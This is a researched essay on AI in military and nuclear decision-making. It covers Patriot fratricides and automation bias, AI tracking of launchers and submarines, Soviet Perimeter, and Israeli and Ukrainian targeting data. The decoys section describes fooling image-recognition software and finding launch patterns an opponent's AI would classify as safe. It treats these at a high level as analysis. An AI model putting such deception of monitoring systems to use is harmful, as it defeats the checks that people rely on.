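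John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with the US Army, traces the mismatch to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that a high tolerance for mistakes was reasonable in a nuclear war, when almost anything arriving from the edge of space would be hostile. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, among airliners, allied jets and stray signals, where the same logic was much more dangerous.

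### The F/A-18 and the missile that two radars saw

On 2 April 2003 US Navy Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery classified the jet as an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery also classified the jet as a missile, with the battery itself as the target. The agreement made the operators "increasingly confident", according to a US Central Command summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two Patriot missiles were fired at the jet, and White was killed.

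The summary did not explain how the operators made the mistake. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) offers a technical reason: when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks". The second radar may therefore have helped cause the error it seemed to confirm. An operator who treated the two reports as independent would have been badly overconfident, as in the last row of the table above.

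Accounts of the launch order also differ. According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, but Hawley remembers a misunderstanding. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could double-check before firing. When the false track appeared, the officer in charge told the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it, so making the launchers ready was enough to start an attack. The missile's seeker then found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18.

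If Hawley is right, the officer wrongly thought there was still one decision to make. The formal safeguard depended on everyone remembering which mode the computers were in. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, describing the system's operations as automated with a human override. Hawley's experience led him to the harsher view that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

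The Army had received warnings. Hawley's 1992 paper had advised caution with automatic mode, and operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. According to Ding, nobody corrected the problem or added it to operator training. Ding puts most of the blame on a development process that sought operators' views only when the design was nearly finished. Hawley agrees about the process but also blames short training and the belief that the system was always right. The two explanations lead to different remedies, such as narrowing the classification rule and training crews to question the system, and neither remedy can replace the other.

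### Experiments on automation bias

In the aircraft losses, the effect of too much trust in a machine is hard to separate from that of too little time or information. Experiments can hold time and information constant. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to tell from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had either 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", whether that adviser had been extensively tested,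 and whether the advice was correct.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. These rates measure reliance on AI, but they include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so a high rate does not by itself mean that people relied on AI too much.

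The participants in the earlier survey were also members of the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 survey participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 percent of the time (20 of 516 rounds) and civilians 9 percent (143 of 1,592). After adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent.

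The researchers think military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap, but they did not test the cause. The cadets were better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than chance. The adjustment for practice scores may not fully account for that difference. The civilians also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common.

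Both groups appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the rounds. This figure doesn't clearly show that too little trust is a bigger problem than too much, because it counts people who kept their answer after correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that some of them may just have felt sure of their answer, and the totals suggest that others were already right and had nothing to change.

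With human and AI advice combined, cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they read that it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. The "tested" advice was no more accurate, because the researchers had decided at random which advice was right. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-placed trust, and in ordinary life it would be. But people who rely on an institution's assurances are safe only if those assurances are sound, and Patriot crews had learned from their own army to trust the software.

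The cadets also worked in far better conditions than a Patriot crew. The analysis of wrong advice used only rounds in which participants could check the aircraft against a printed guide, while the crew that shot down the Tornado saw only a symbol. The experiment also did not cover people who fail to act because a machine gives no warning, or operators who have seen a system be correct for months. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these mistakes when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A nuclear warning system that correctly raises no alarm for years would probably lead its operators to trust it in this way.

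### What a human check needs

Time is the most obvious requirement, but waiting can be dangerous. Petrov could wait several minutes, and if the attack had been real, other people would still have had some time to respond. The Patriot crew thought a missile was about to hit their own radar, so waiting might have killed them. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile would often have hit before permission came. By luck, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

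Even with plenty of time, people need evidence from another source, such as a different type of radar, a phone line to an air base that is expecting a returning jet, or knowledge of how the enemy fights. The Ministry of Defence thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Staying vigilant is also difficult. After the 2003 losses, an Army general asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very bad at this and that it is unreasonable to expect it of them.

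Giving people more control does not guarantee better decisions. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had supplied accurate data showing that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. According to Ding, the display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to work this out by comparing readings during a battle. An engineer on the project had unsuccessfully argued for such an indicator in the 1970s. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* likewise concludes that the design of a display can mislead even highly trained users such as pilots.

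Operators must also feel free to say the machine is wrong. In December 2024, after months of missile attacks by Yemen's Houthi forces, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Both airmen survived. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes a lack of "forceful backup," the Navy's term for crew members speaking up firmly when they see a mistake.

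The Army now teaches Patriot trainees to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that their training was still too short and that similar errors still occurred in tests. He also complained that officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the console was enough to satisfy a rule requiring human control. The same criticism could apply to promises of human control over nuclear weapons. Petrov's superiors praised him at first, then reprimanded him for failing to record the incident in the duty log. He received no reward and moved to a less sensitive post. He believed that rewarding him would have meant punishing the influential scientists who had built the warning system.

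## Automatic retaliation and the search for hidden missiles

A government can risk doubting a warning, as Petrov did, if it expects enough of its nuclear weapons to survive a real attack. It can harden them, for instance in concrete silos, or hide them. Missiles have become accurate enough to destroy silos, so nuclear states now rely heavily on submarines and on mobile launchers, large vehicles that carry and fire a missile. *AI and ISR*, an essay on AI in surveillance, describes hiding as cheaper because a weapon the enemy can't find doesn't need armour.

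AI could weaken this protection even if it has no role in ordering a launch. Software that compares satellite images, radio signals and underwater sound might pick out a launcher among thousands of lorries, or the sound of a submarine in a noisy sea. The side that owns the software may not intend to attack, but its rival can't be sure of that. The rival might scatter its launchers at the first sign of trouble, which can look like preparation for an attack. It might plan to launch on warning, firing when sensors report incoming missiles but before any have landed, and so risk starting a war because sensors mistook sunlight on clouds for missiles. Or it might automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union partly did.

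### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, ten survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher rises to 97 percent, three survive on average, and the chance that none survives rises to 0.97^100, or about 5 percent, which is roughly 1,800 times as high.

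Reaching 97 percent would be hard, because the attacker would have to find, say, 98.5 percent of the launchers and then destroy 98.5 percent of those. Even then, three surviving missiles could destroy several cities. But a missile defence has a much better chance against three missiles than against a hundred. Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield could not have stopped thousands of missiles at once, so Soviet leaders assumed that it was meant to stop the few left after an American first strike, according to *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009).

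In practice the launchers' fates would not be independent. A radio signal that every crew sends before moving could expose all of them, and a new kind of camouflage could hide all of them. Suppose the attacker's tracking software works on nine days out of ten, giving a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, and fails badly on the tenth, when the chance is only 9 percent. The average is still 90 percent, but the chance of a perfect strike is far higher:

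| Attack on 100 launchers | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance for each, independent | 10 | 0.003% |
| 97% chance for each, independent | 3 | 5% |
| 90% on average, but the software fails one day in ten | 10 | 33% |

In the last case the attacker also has a one in ten chance of leaving about 91 launchers intact. That risk would make a cautious attacker hold back, but a cautious defender would still prepare to fire early because of the 33 percent. A tracking system can therefore frighten the other side into a more dangerous posture even when it is too unreliable to use.

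The defender has to guess all these numbers, since no state publishes the success rate of its tracking software. Suppose the defender's analysts think there is an 80 percent chance that the rival's software is useless and a 20 percent chance that it lets the rival destroy each launcher with 99 percent probability. They would then estimate about a 7 percent chance of losing every launcher in an attack, even though they think the software probably doesn't work. They would have little reason to believe the rival if it said the software didn't work.

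### The RAND study and mobile launchers

The defender's belief is also central to *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system only has to seem capable to be destabilising, and that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works.

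The study draws on three workshops in May and June 2017, each with 15 to 19 participants, at which specialists in AI and nuclear security discussed the world of 2040. Participants broadly agreed that AI could undermine strategic stability, but disagreed about how. Those Geist and Lohn call "Complacents" thought the data were too poor and the problem too complex even for advanced AI. "Alarmists" thought software that barely worked would be enough to panic a rival. "Subversionists" focused on how easily an adversary could deceive the software. The study is a good guide to these arguments, but the groups were too small and selective to show how many experts hold each view.

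RAND's model of an attack on mobile launchers gives firmer evidence. Even if a satellite locates a launcher exactly, the launcher can drive away before a weapon arrives. At 40 kilometres per hour, it could be anywhere within about 140 square kilometres after ten minutes, or about 13 square kilometres after three. In the model, covering the area one launcher could reach took three 475-kiloton warheads with a flight time of ten minutes, or five 100-kiloton warheads. At that rate, an attack on 100 launchers would use 300 to 500 warheads. An attack with accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by took only one or two missiles per launcher, and at a range of a few minutes' flight even conventional weapons might be enough.

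A threat to use conventional weapons would be far more believable than a threat to use nuclear ones. But the attacker would have to station them near the launchers, where the other side would probably notice them. Geist and Lohn see a chance for arms control. States could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance from the launchers, and inspectors can verify the position of a missile battery more easily than the quality of an algorithm.

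The United States has pursued this kind of tracking for decades. The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, in the late 1980s, was an attempt to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing Soviet mobile launchers. Geist and Lohn think that fear of American tracking has already changed Russia's forces. Around 2000, Russia expected its mobile missiles to survive an attack and planned to scrap its large silo-based ones. It has since invested in a new silo-based missile, Sarmat, which would probably be useless unless launched during an attack. Russia is also developing Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would carry a huge warhead across an ocean and steer itself around defences. Geist and Lohn infer these motives partly from debates in the Russian military press. Russia also had other worries, including American missile defence.

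Tracking matters less if the launchers are not on the road. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Russia and China keep theirs in garrison in peacetime, so a surprise attack could hit them at known locations. Pimpale thinks satellites and AI image analysis could still find most of the launchers after they dispersed in a crisis, although the defender could add tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. If so, a government that feared an attack would have a strong reason to disperse its launchers early.

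### Why submarines are harder to find

Seawater blocks most of the signals that satellites and radars use. Underwater microphones can pick up a submarine's sound only at short range. According to the Hoover Institution, the easiest way to track a submarine is to follow it out of its home port. Better software can separate a weak signal from noise, but only if the signal reaches the sensor.

Recent assessments are mostly reassuring. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the main technologies that might expose missile submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. Only the use of AI to process passive sonar, which listens for a submarine without sending out a pulse, offered a real improvement. Sanchez judged even this improvement to be gradual and thought a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025)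 reached a similar conclusion for at least the next 20 years, arguing that a navy can use the same technologies to protect its own submarines and that protection is likely to improve faster than detection.

An attacker would also have to find every submarine before any of them could fire. Sanchez calls the necessary search massive and notes that experts widely consider it far beyond what any state can do. However, submarine fleets are small, so they get less protection from numbers. If a country has four submarines at sea and an attacker has a 50 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all four is about 6 percent. If the chance for each rises to 90 percent, the chance of destroying all four rises to 66 percent, compared with 1 in 38,000 for the 100 launchers. A submarine fleet's safety therefore depends on keeping the chance of detection very low.

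That chance varies by country. DW reports that Chinese submarines lack direct access to deep water and that rivals' sensors can easily locate them in the waters they use now. China is also improving its own ability to hunt submarines. In *Statement for the Record*, prepared for a US congressional commission, Erickson (2026) writes that China has several layers of sensors inside the First Island Chain, the line of islands running south from Japan past Taiwan, but much weaker coverage beyond it. Erickson also thinks that the US Navy's underwater advantages are eroding.

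The sceptics have two replies to the reassuring studies. BASIC, a British think tank, and British Pugwash warn against treating submarines as permanently invulnerable, although they also point out that fears of a "transparent" ocean have been premature since the 1970s and 1980s. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build, so the leading country could outbuild its rivals before they had time to respond. Studies of individual sensors don't rule this out, because the physical limits on one microphone's range don't limit how many microphones a country can afford. But the argument depends on a forecast about manufacturing and on the weaker side not reacting while its rival deploys the sensors.

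### Decoys and deception

A defender can protect its launchers by misleading whoever reads the sensor data. Suppose the country with 100 launchers builds 400 convincing decoys, and the attacker has 200 weapons, each certain to destroy whatever it hits. The attacker can destroy only 40 percent of the 500 objects, so about 60 real launchers survive even though the satellites found every one. Software that could tell real launchers from decoys would undo most of this gain.

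That software could also be deceived. In tests on image recognition, researchers have altered pictures in ways no person would notice and made the software put them in whatever category the researchers chose. Geist and Lohn point out that this can work even when the deceiver has no access to the system. At the RAND workshops, a group that included a prominent AI expert expected this weakness to last and concluded that states could use it to keep their launchers hidden. Policy officials preferred the simpler option of attacking the sensors and communications network that serve the AI.

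A successful trick would probably work against every launcher at once, a correlated failure that should make an attacker cautious. But a trick usually works only while it stays secret, so the defender can't use it to discourage an attack, and the attacker may go ahead because its software appears to work. Deception can also encourage an attack, as in Geist and Lohn's example of a state that thinks it can strike first without retaliation because it believes it has found a pattern of launches that its opponent's AI will classify as safe.

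### How Perimeter worked

A country can also lose its ability to retaliate if its weapons survive but everyone with the authority to use them is dead. Soviet leaders feared this in the early 1980s, so their military built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand.

American intelligence watched a Soviet test on 13 November 1984 without grasping its significance. Blair (1993) reconstructed the test in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* from interviews with American officials and with Russians who had designed and operated the system. The Soviet General Staff sent a message to a radio station near Moscow, which passed a launch order to a rocket at a test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a long-range missile, which launched from its silo toward the Kamchatka peninsula in the Soviet Far East.

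Perimeter was normally dormant. In a crisis, the General Staff would activate it with a message containing part of the codes for unlocking the missiles. The system would then monitor for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Thompson lists seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors for this purpose. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, mentioned sensors for light, radioactivity and pressure in an interview printed in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995).

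If the sensors detected an explosion, the system would test its links to the General Staff. If the links still worked and no further signs of attack appeared for probably 15 minutes to an hour, it would shut down on the assumption that someone was alive to give orders. If the links had failed, authority to launch would pass to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. Command rockets would then fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, broadcasting orders to the surviving missiles.

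Requiring both explosions and broken communications guarded against some false alarms. When an interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set Perimeter off, Korobushin answered only that it was not switched on. His answer is reassuring about peacetime, but the system would be on during a crisis, when a mistake would matter most.

Russia has officially revealed very little about Perimeter. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that the system existed and was on duty. Its starting date is uncertain. Ryabikhin gives 1986, citing the defence ministry's website, while Thompson gives 1985. Claims that it now runs on AI software come from Russian media and unconfirmed reports.

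### Whether a person had to decide

Former Soviet officials disagree about whether Perimeter could launch missiles without a human decision. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who helped to build Perimeter, told Thompson that the high command had rejected every fully automatic design and that the people in the bunker "can" launch, stressing the word "can". Geist and Lohn accept this version. Korobushin said that there was "no need for anyone to push a button". Colonel-General Adrian Danilevich, an adviser to the General Staff, said that the Soviets had explored an automatic trigger but stopped because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several other interviewees said that the military had deployed such a trigger for use in a crisis (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*).

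Some of the disagreement may be about words. Korobushin was describing how the command rockets would send codes directly to the missiles, so he may have meant that no crew in a missile silo had to press anything. His interviewer also worked from notes rather than a recording. Blair's account falls between the two versions, saying that a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else was automatic. If so, people were part of Perimeter, but it is unclear whether anyone expected them to make a judgement.

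Even in Yarynich's version, the human check is weak. The officer might be 25 years old and sealed underground, with no way to telephone anyone and instruments indicating that the country's leaders were dead. Unlike Petrov, the officer would have a strong motive for revenge and no second source of evidence. Thompson asked Yarynich whether he would launch in that position, and Yarynich replied that he could not say.

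### Whether Perimeter made it easier to wait

Perimeter's defenders argue that it made nuclear war less likely. A leader who believes that a first strike will make retaliation impossible has to decide whether to launch before the enemy missiles land. With Perimeter switched on, Yarynich said, that leader could wait when a radar signal was ambiguous, because the country would still strike back if the attack was real. Nuclear explosions at home are much easier to confirm than launches thousands of kilometres away. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter's purpose was to cool down "hotheads and extremists" in Moscow.

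This would explain why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. The Americans would have needed to know about the system for it to deter them, but not for it to calm Soviet leaders. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state for most of his presidency, said he had never heard of it, and the Soviet military did not even tell its own arms negotiators. Thompson reports that the secrecy was also partly due to fear that the Americans would learn how to disable the system.

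The argument is logical, but there is little evidence that it described real decisions. That evidence comes from people who were proud of the system, and no record shows a Soviet leader choosing to wait because of it. The Soviet Union also kept preparing to launch before enemy missiles landed. Korobushin said that radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact and that an order would take 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, which left the leaders more than ten minutes to decide. He called this capability the main objective of the control system he was responsible for.

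Perimeter also protects only the order to retaliate, not the missiles needed to carry it out. Viktor Yesin, a retired general of the Russian missile forces, said in an interview quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* that Perimeter still worked and had been improved, but that by the time it operated Russia would have few missiles left. If AI tracking did put mobile launchers at risk, Russia would have less reason to wait, and launching on warning would look more attractive than relying on an automatic system that might have few or no missiles to launch.

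The United States relied on people to order retaliation if its leaders were killed. For three decades it kept aircraft in the air with crews who could give the order, and it told the Soviets about them. Some Americans now want more automation. In 2019 the analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American Dead Hand based on AI, because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave so little time to respond.

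### Experiments on automated threats

A government might also automate a launch to frighten an opponent. In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, so a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has an advantage. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether handing a nuclear decision to a computer works the same way.

Their participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. In a later version, he threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision, and others that an AI system would launch automatically. After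 each version, participants estimated the chance of a nuclear launch if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, and said whether they would support doing so.

The first experiment, in September 2023, used 800 members of the British public. Those who read about the automatic system put the chance of a launch about 12 percentage points higher than those who read about Putin's decision. They also rated an accidental launch about 13 points more likely. Of those who read about the automatic system, 20 percent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. The automatic threat was still more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

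The third experiment, in October 2024, involved 117 members of the British Parliament, each of whom read both kinds of nuclear threat. The MPs found the two threats about equally credible, putting the chance of a launch at 39.1 percent with the automatic system and 38.5 percent with Putin in charge. They also saw no significant difference in the risk of accidents. But support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automatic, a net shift of roughly ten MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about a machine that nobody could bargain with, or may have thought that backing down from it would be easier to justify to voters.

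The size of automation's effect on MPs depends on the measure. On the seven-point scale, automatic threats reduced support by 0.56 points compared with the vague warning, but making the threat explicit accounted for 0.39 of that. When the researchers reduced the answers to support or no support, automation accounted for about 9 of the 13 percentage points by which support fell. The result for MPs is therefore suggestive, and weaker than the result for the public.

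The scenario also removed the problem of proving that the system worked, because participants read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed it was switched on. In a real crisis, an opponent might suspect that the system did not exist or that Putin could override it, and showing how it worked could help the opponent disable it. Automation may also have political drawbacks. In the public experiments, explicit nuclear threats of either kind raised support for military spending and lowered support for nuclear disarmament compared with the vague warning. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch systems, but they warn that other governments may be tempted by them.

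## Models trained on wartime data in Israel and Ukraine

Israel has reportedly trained models on its surveillance of Palestinians, and Ukraine trains models on images from drones over the front. The assumptions in software that learns from conflict data come from the records used to train it. In the earlier Soviet systems, people supplied the assumptions: designers chose the conditions under which Perimeter would act, and KGB experts based VRYAN's weights on their reading of the Second World War.

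### Unit 8200's language model

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, intercepts calls and messages. *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine with The Guardian and the Israeli outlet Local Call, reported that the unit was training a language model on Palestinians' conversations. The evidence came from three unnamed Israeli security sources and a public lecture by Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader.

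After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the unit first asked OpenAI for direct access to the underlying model so that it could run it on its own closed network. OpenAI refused, though the army later bought access to the company's technology through Microsoft. Existing models also handled only standard Arabic, the language of newspapers and official documents, while Palestinians talk to each other in dialect. Transcripts of spoken dialect are scarce on the internet, so the unit trained its model on its intercepts. One source put the training data at about 100 billion words. According to The Jerusalem Post, the model covers Lebanese as well as Palestinian dialects, and its developers also taught it the military terms that armed groups use.

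Many of the conversations have no intelligence value. One source gave the example of a caller who is waiting by the school and tells someone to come outside, and described such talk as "gold" for training. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next words in a text, so this call would teach it how Palestinians speak without marking either person as dangerous.

The risk arises when an officer asks the finished model about somebody. Ori Goshen is joint head of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, whose employees worked on the project as reservists. He said an officer could use such a tool to find out whether two people had ever met. That answer may be wrong, but the officer can look for the original message. If the officer asks who is likely to carry out the next attack, there is no such message, and the answer will depend on whatever resemblances the model has learned. Goshen warned that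 such models often give answers that make no sense.

The investigation could not establish whether the army had begun using the model, which was still in training in the second half of 2024. The army was already using smaller language models in the West Bank to translate conversations into Hebrew and search for words that suggested "troublemaking". One source said it had also used language models to predict who might throw stones at soldiers. Intelligence sources worried less about the accuracy of these tools than about the number of arrests they made possible, because a vague suspicion was often enough to hold someone without trial.

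The army did not answer specific questions about the model. It told the investigators that any use of technology went through "a rigorous process led by professionals", and told The Jerusalem Post that it could not discuss its methods. The model is separate from Genie, a chatbot that answers officers' questions from the army's operational data. The New Arab's *Israel using AI chatbot 'Genie' to carry out military operations in Gaza* cites Israeli press reports that every Israeli command centre has Genie.

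### How Lavender reportedly worked

Lavender reportedly scored people as possible targets. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation that relied on six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. According to them, the software analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held about 37,000 people, or 1.6 percent of the population.

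At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and judged 90 percent of them correct. The army then approved sweeping use of the list. One officer, B., described spending about 20 seconds on each junior suspect to confirm that the target was a man. The army believed that the armed wings had no women, so this check could flag women as errors but could not detect men who were listed by mistake.

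The army disputes much of this in a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024).

| | Officers quoted by +972 Magazine | The army's statement |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that rates how likely a person is to be a militant | "Not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence |
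| What a listing meant | For junior suspects, soldiers had to treat it almost as an order | It is not a list of confirmed operatives who may be attacked |
| Human review | About 20 seconds, to check that the target was a man | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| Civilian deaths | In the first weeks, a fixed limit of up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant | Commanders assess the expected harm separately for each target |

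The accounts may conflict partly because practice differed from orders. The army's directives could have required an independent examination while officers under pressure spent 20 seconds on it. That difference cannot explain the army's further claim that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200 gave a presentation on a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024), which studied the presentation, believes that the tool was Lavender or shared its underlying technology. The presentation is good evidence that the army had such software, but not that officers neglected to check its output two years after its first use. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the army's systems.

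The size of the list helps explain why officers might have cut the checks short. Investigating each of 37,000 people for an hour would take about 460 officers two 40-hour weeks. At 20 seconds per person, one officer could finish in about 206 hours. B. also defended the software by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument because grief and anger distort judgement, but it holds only if the data behind the mechanism are better than the soldier's guess.

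If the 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The number may have been higher, because B. said officers attacked at a lower threshold on days when they were short of targets. For example, if 90 percent of the 20,000 people with the highest ratings were militants, but only 60 percent of the next 17,000 were, the whole list would be 76 percent correct. Officers who remembered the first check might still believe it was 90 percent correct.

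### How suspicion becomes a label

Developers train a classifier on examples that already come with an answer, called a label. The label "militant" usually comes from an intelligence agency's earlier judgement, which may have been wrong and is harder to check than the label "cat" on a photograph.

Human Rights Watch thinks Lavender probably uses positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, developers give the software data on people the army already suspects and on many others whose status is unknown. The software looks for features that are more common among the suspects, then rates how closely everyone else resembles them. The data need not include anyone confirmed to be a civilian.

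The method can work well if the known suspects are a fair sample of all militants. Intelligence agencies rarely have such a sample, because they find people by following leads. If an agency found most of its suspects by watching one messaging group, the software would learn to treat membership in that group as a strong sign of militancy. It would give a low rating to a militant who never joined and a high one to a plumber who joined to find work.

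A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 describes a "target machine" much like Lavender. It lists features that could raise a person's rating, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. People in a war zone lose phones and flee their homes, so many civilians would fit this description. Nobody has confirmed that Lavender used these features.

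A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that its developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. Software trained on rescue workers as examples of militants will search for people who communicate as rescue workers do. According to the officers, Lavender flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone.

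The army's sample check could easily have missed this problem. Staff checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas. If they used the same loose definition as the developers, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct answer. The sample size is less of a worry. With 300 names, a 90 percent result has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Checking 3,000 names would have narrowed the margin to about 1 point without correcting the definition.

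### Ukraine's battlefield footage

Much of Ukraine's data shows objects such as tanks, which are easier to label than militants. In March 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data* that companies and allies could train models on images from tens of thousands of combat flights. DW reports that the underlying archive holds more than two million hours of drone footage and grows by over five terabytes every day.

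The training platform, Avengers Labs, contains 5 million frames in which annotators have marked tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Most come from DELTA, Ukraine's battle-management system. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in an August 2026 news release, *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, that a detection system trained on these frames already processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. The ministry gave no false-alarm rate with the 70 percent figure, which makes it hard to interpret, because software that marked every object in every frame would find 100 percent of targets.

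Models trained on the data also steer drones during the final part of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target. Others let a drone search an area, find a target and act without further instructions. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, lists forecasting enemy behaviour as one use of AI in DELTA. Forecasting is much harder than identifying equipment, because recognising a tank does not reveal what its commander plans to do.

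Partners can train models inside the platform but cannot download the data. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine anonymises the material and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. Britain agreed in August to become the first foreign partner and in September invited up to a dozen companies to apply. Denmark joined in November, according to *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026).

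The ban on downloads also gives Ukraine some bargaining power. In *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that partners who need fresh data have to maintain their relationship with Ukraine. Even the United States is short of usable military data. Its warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, but the navy keeps only a tiny fraction.

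### What the records leave out

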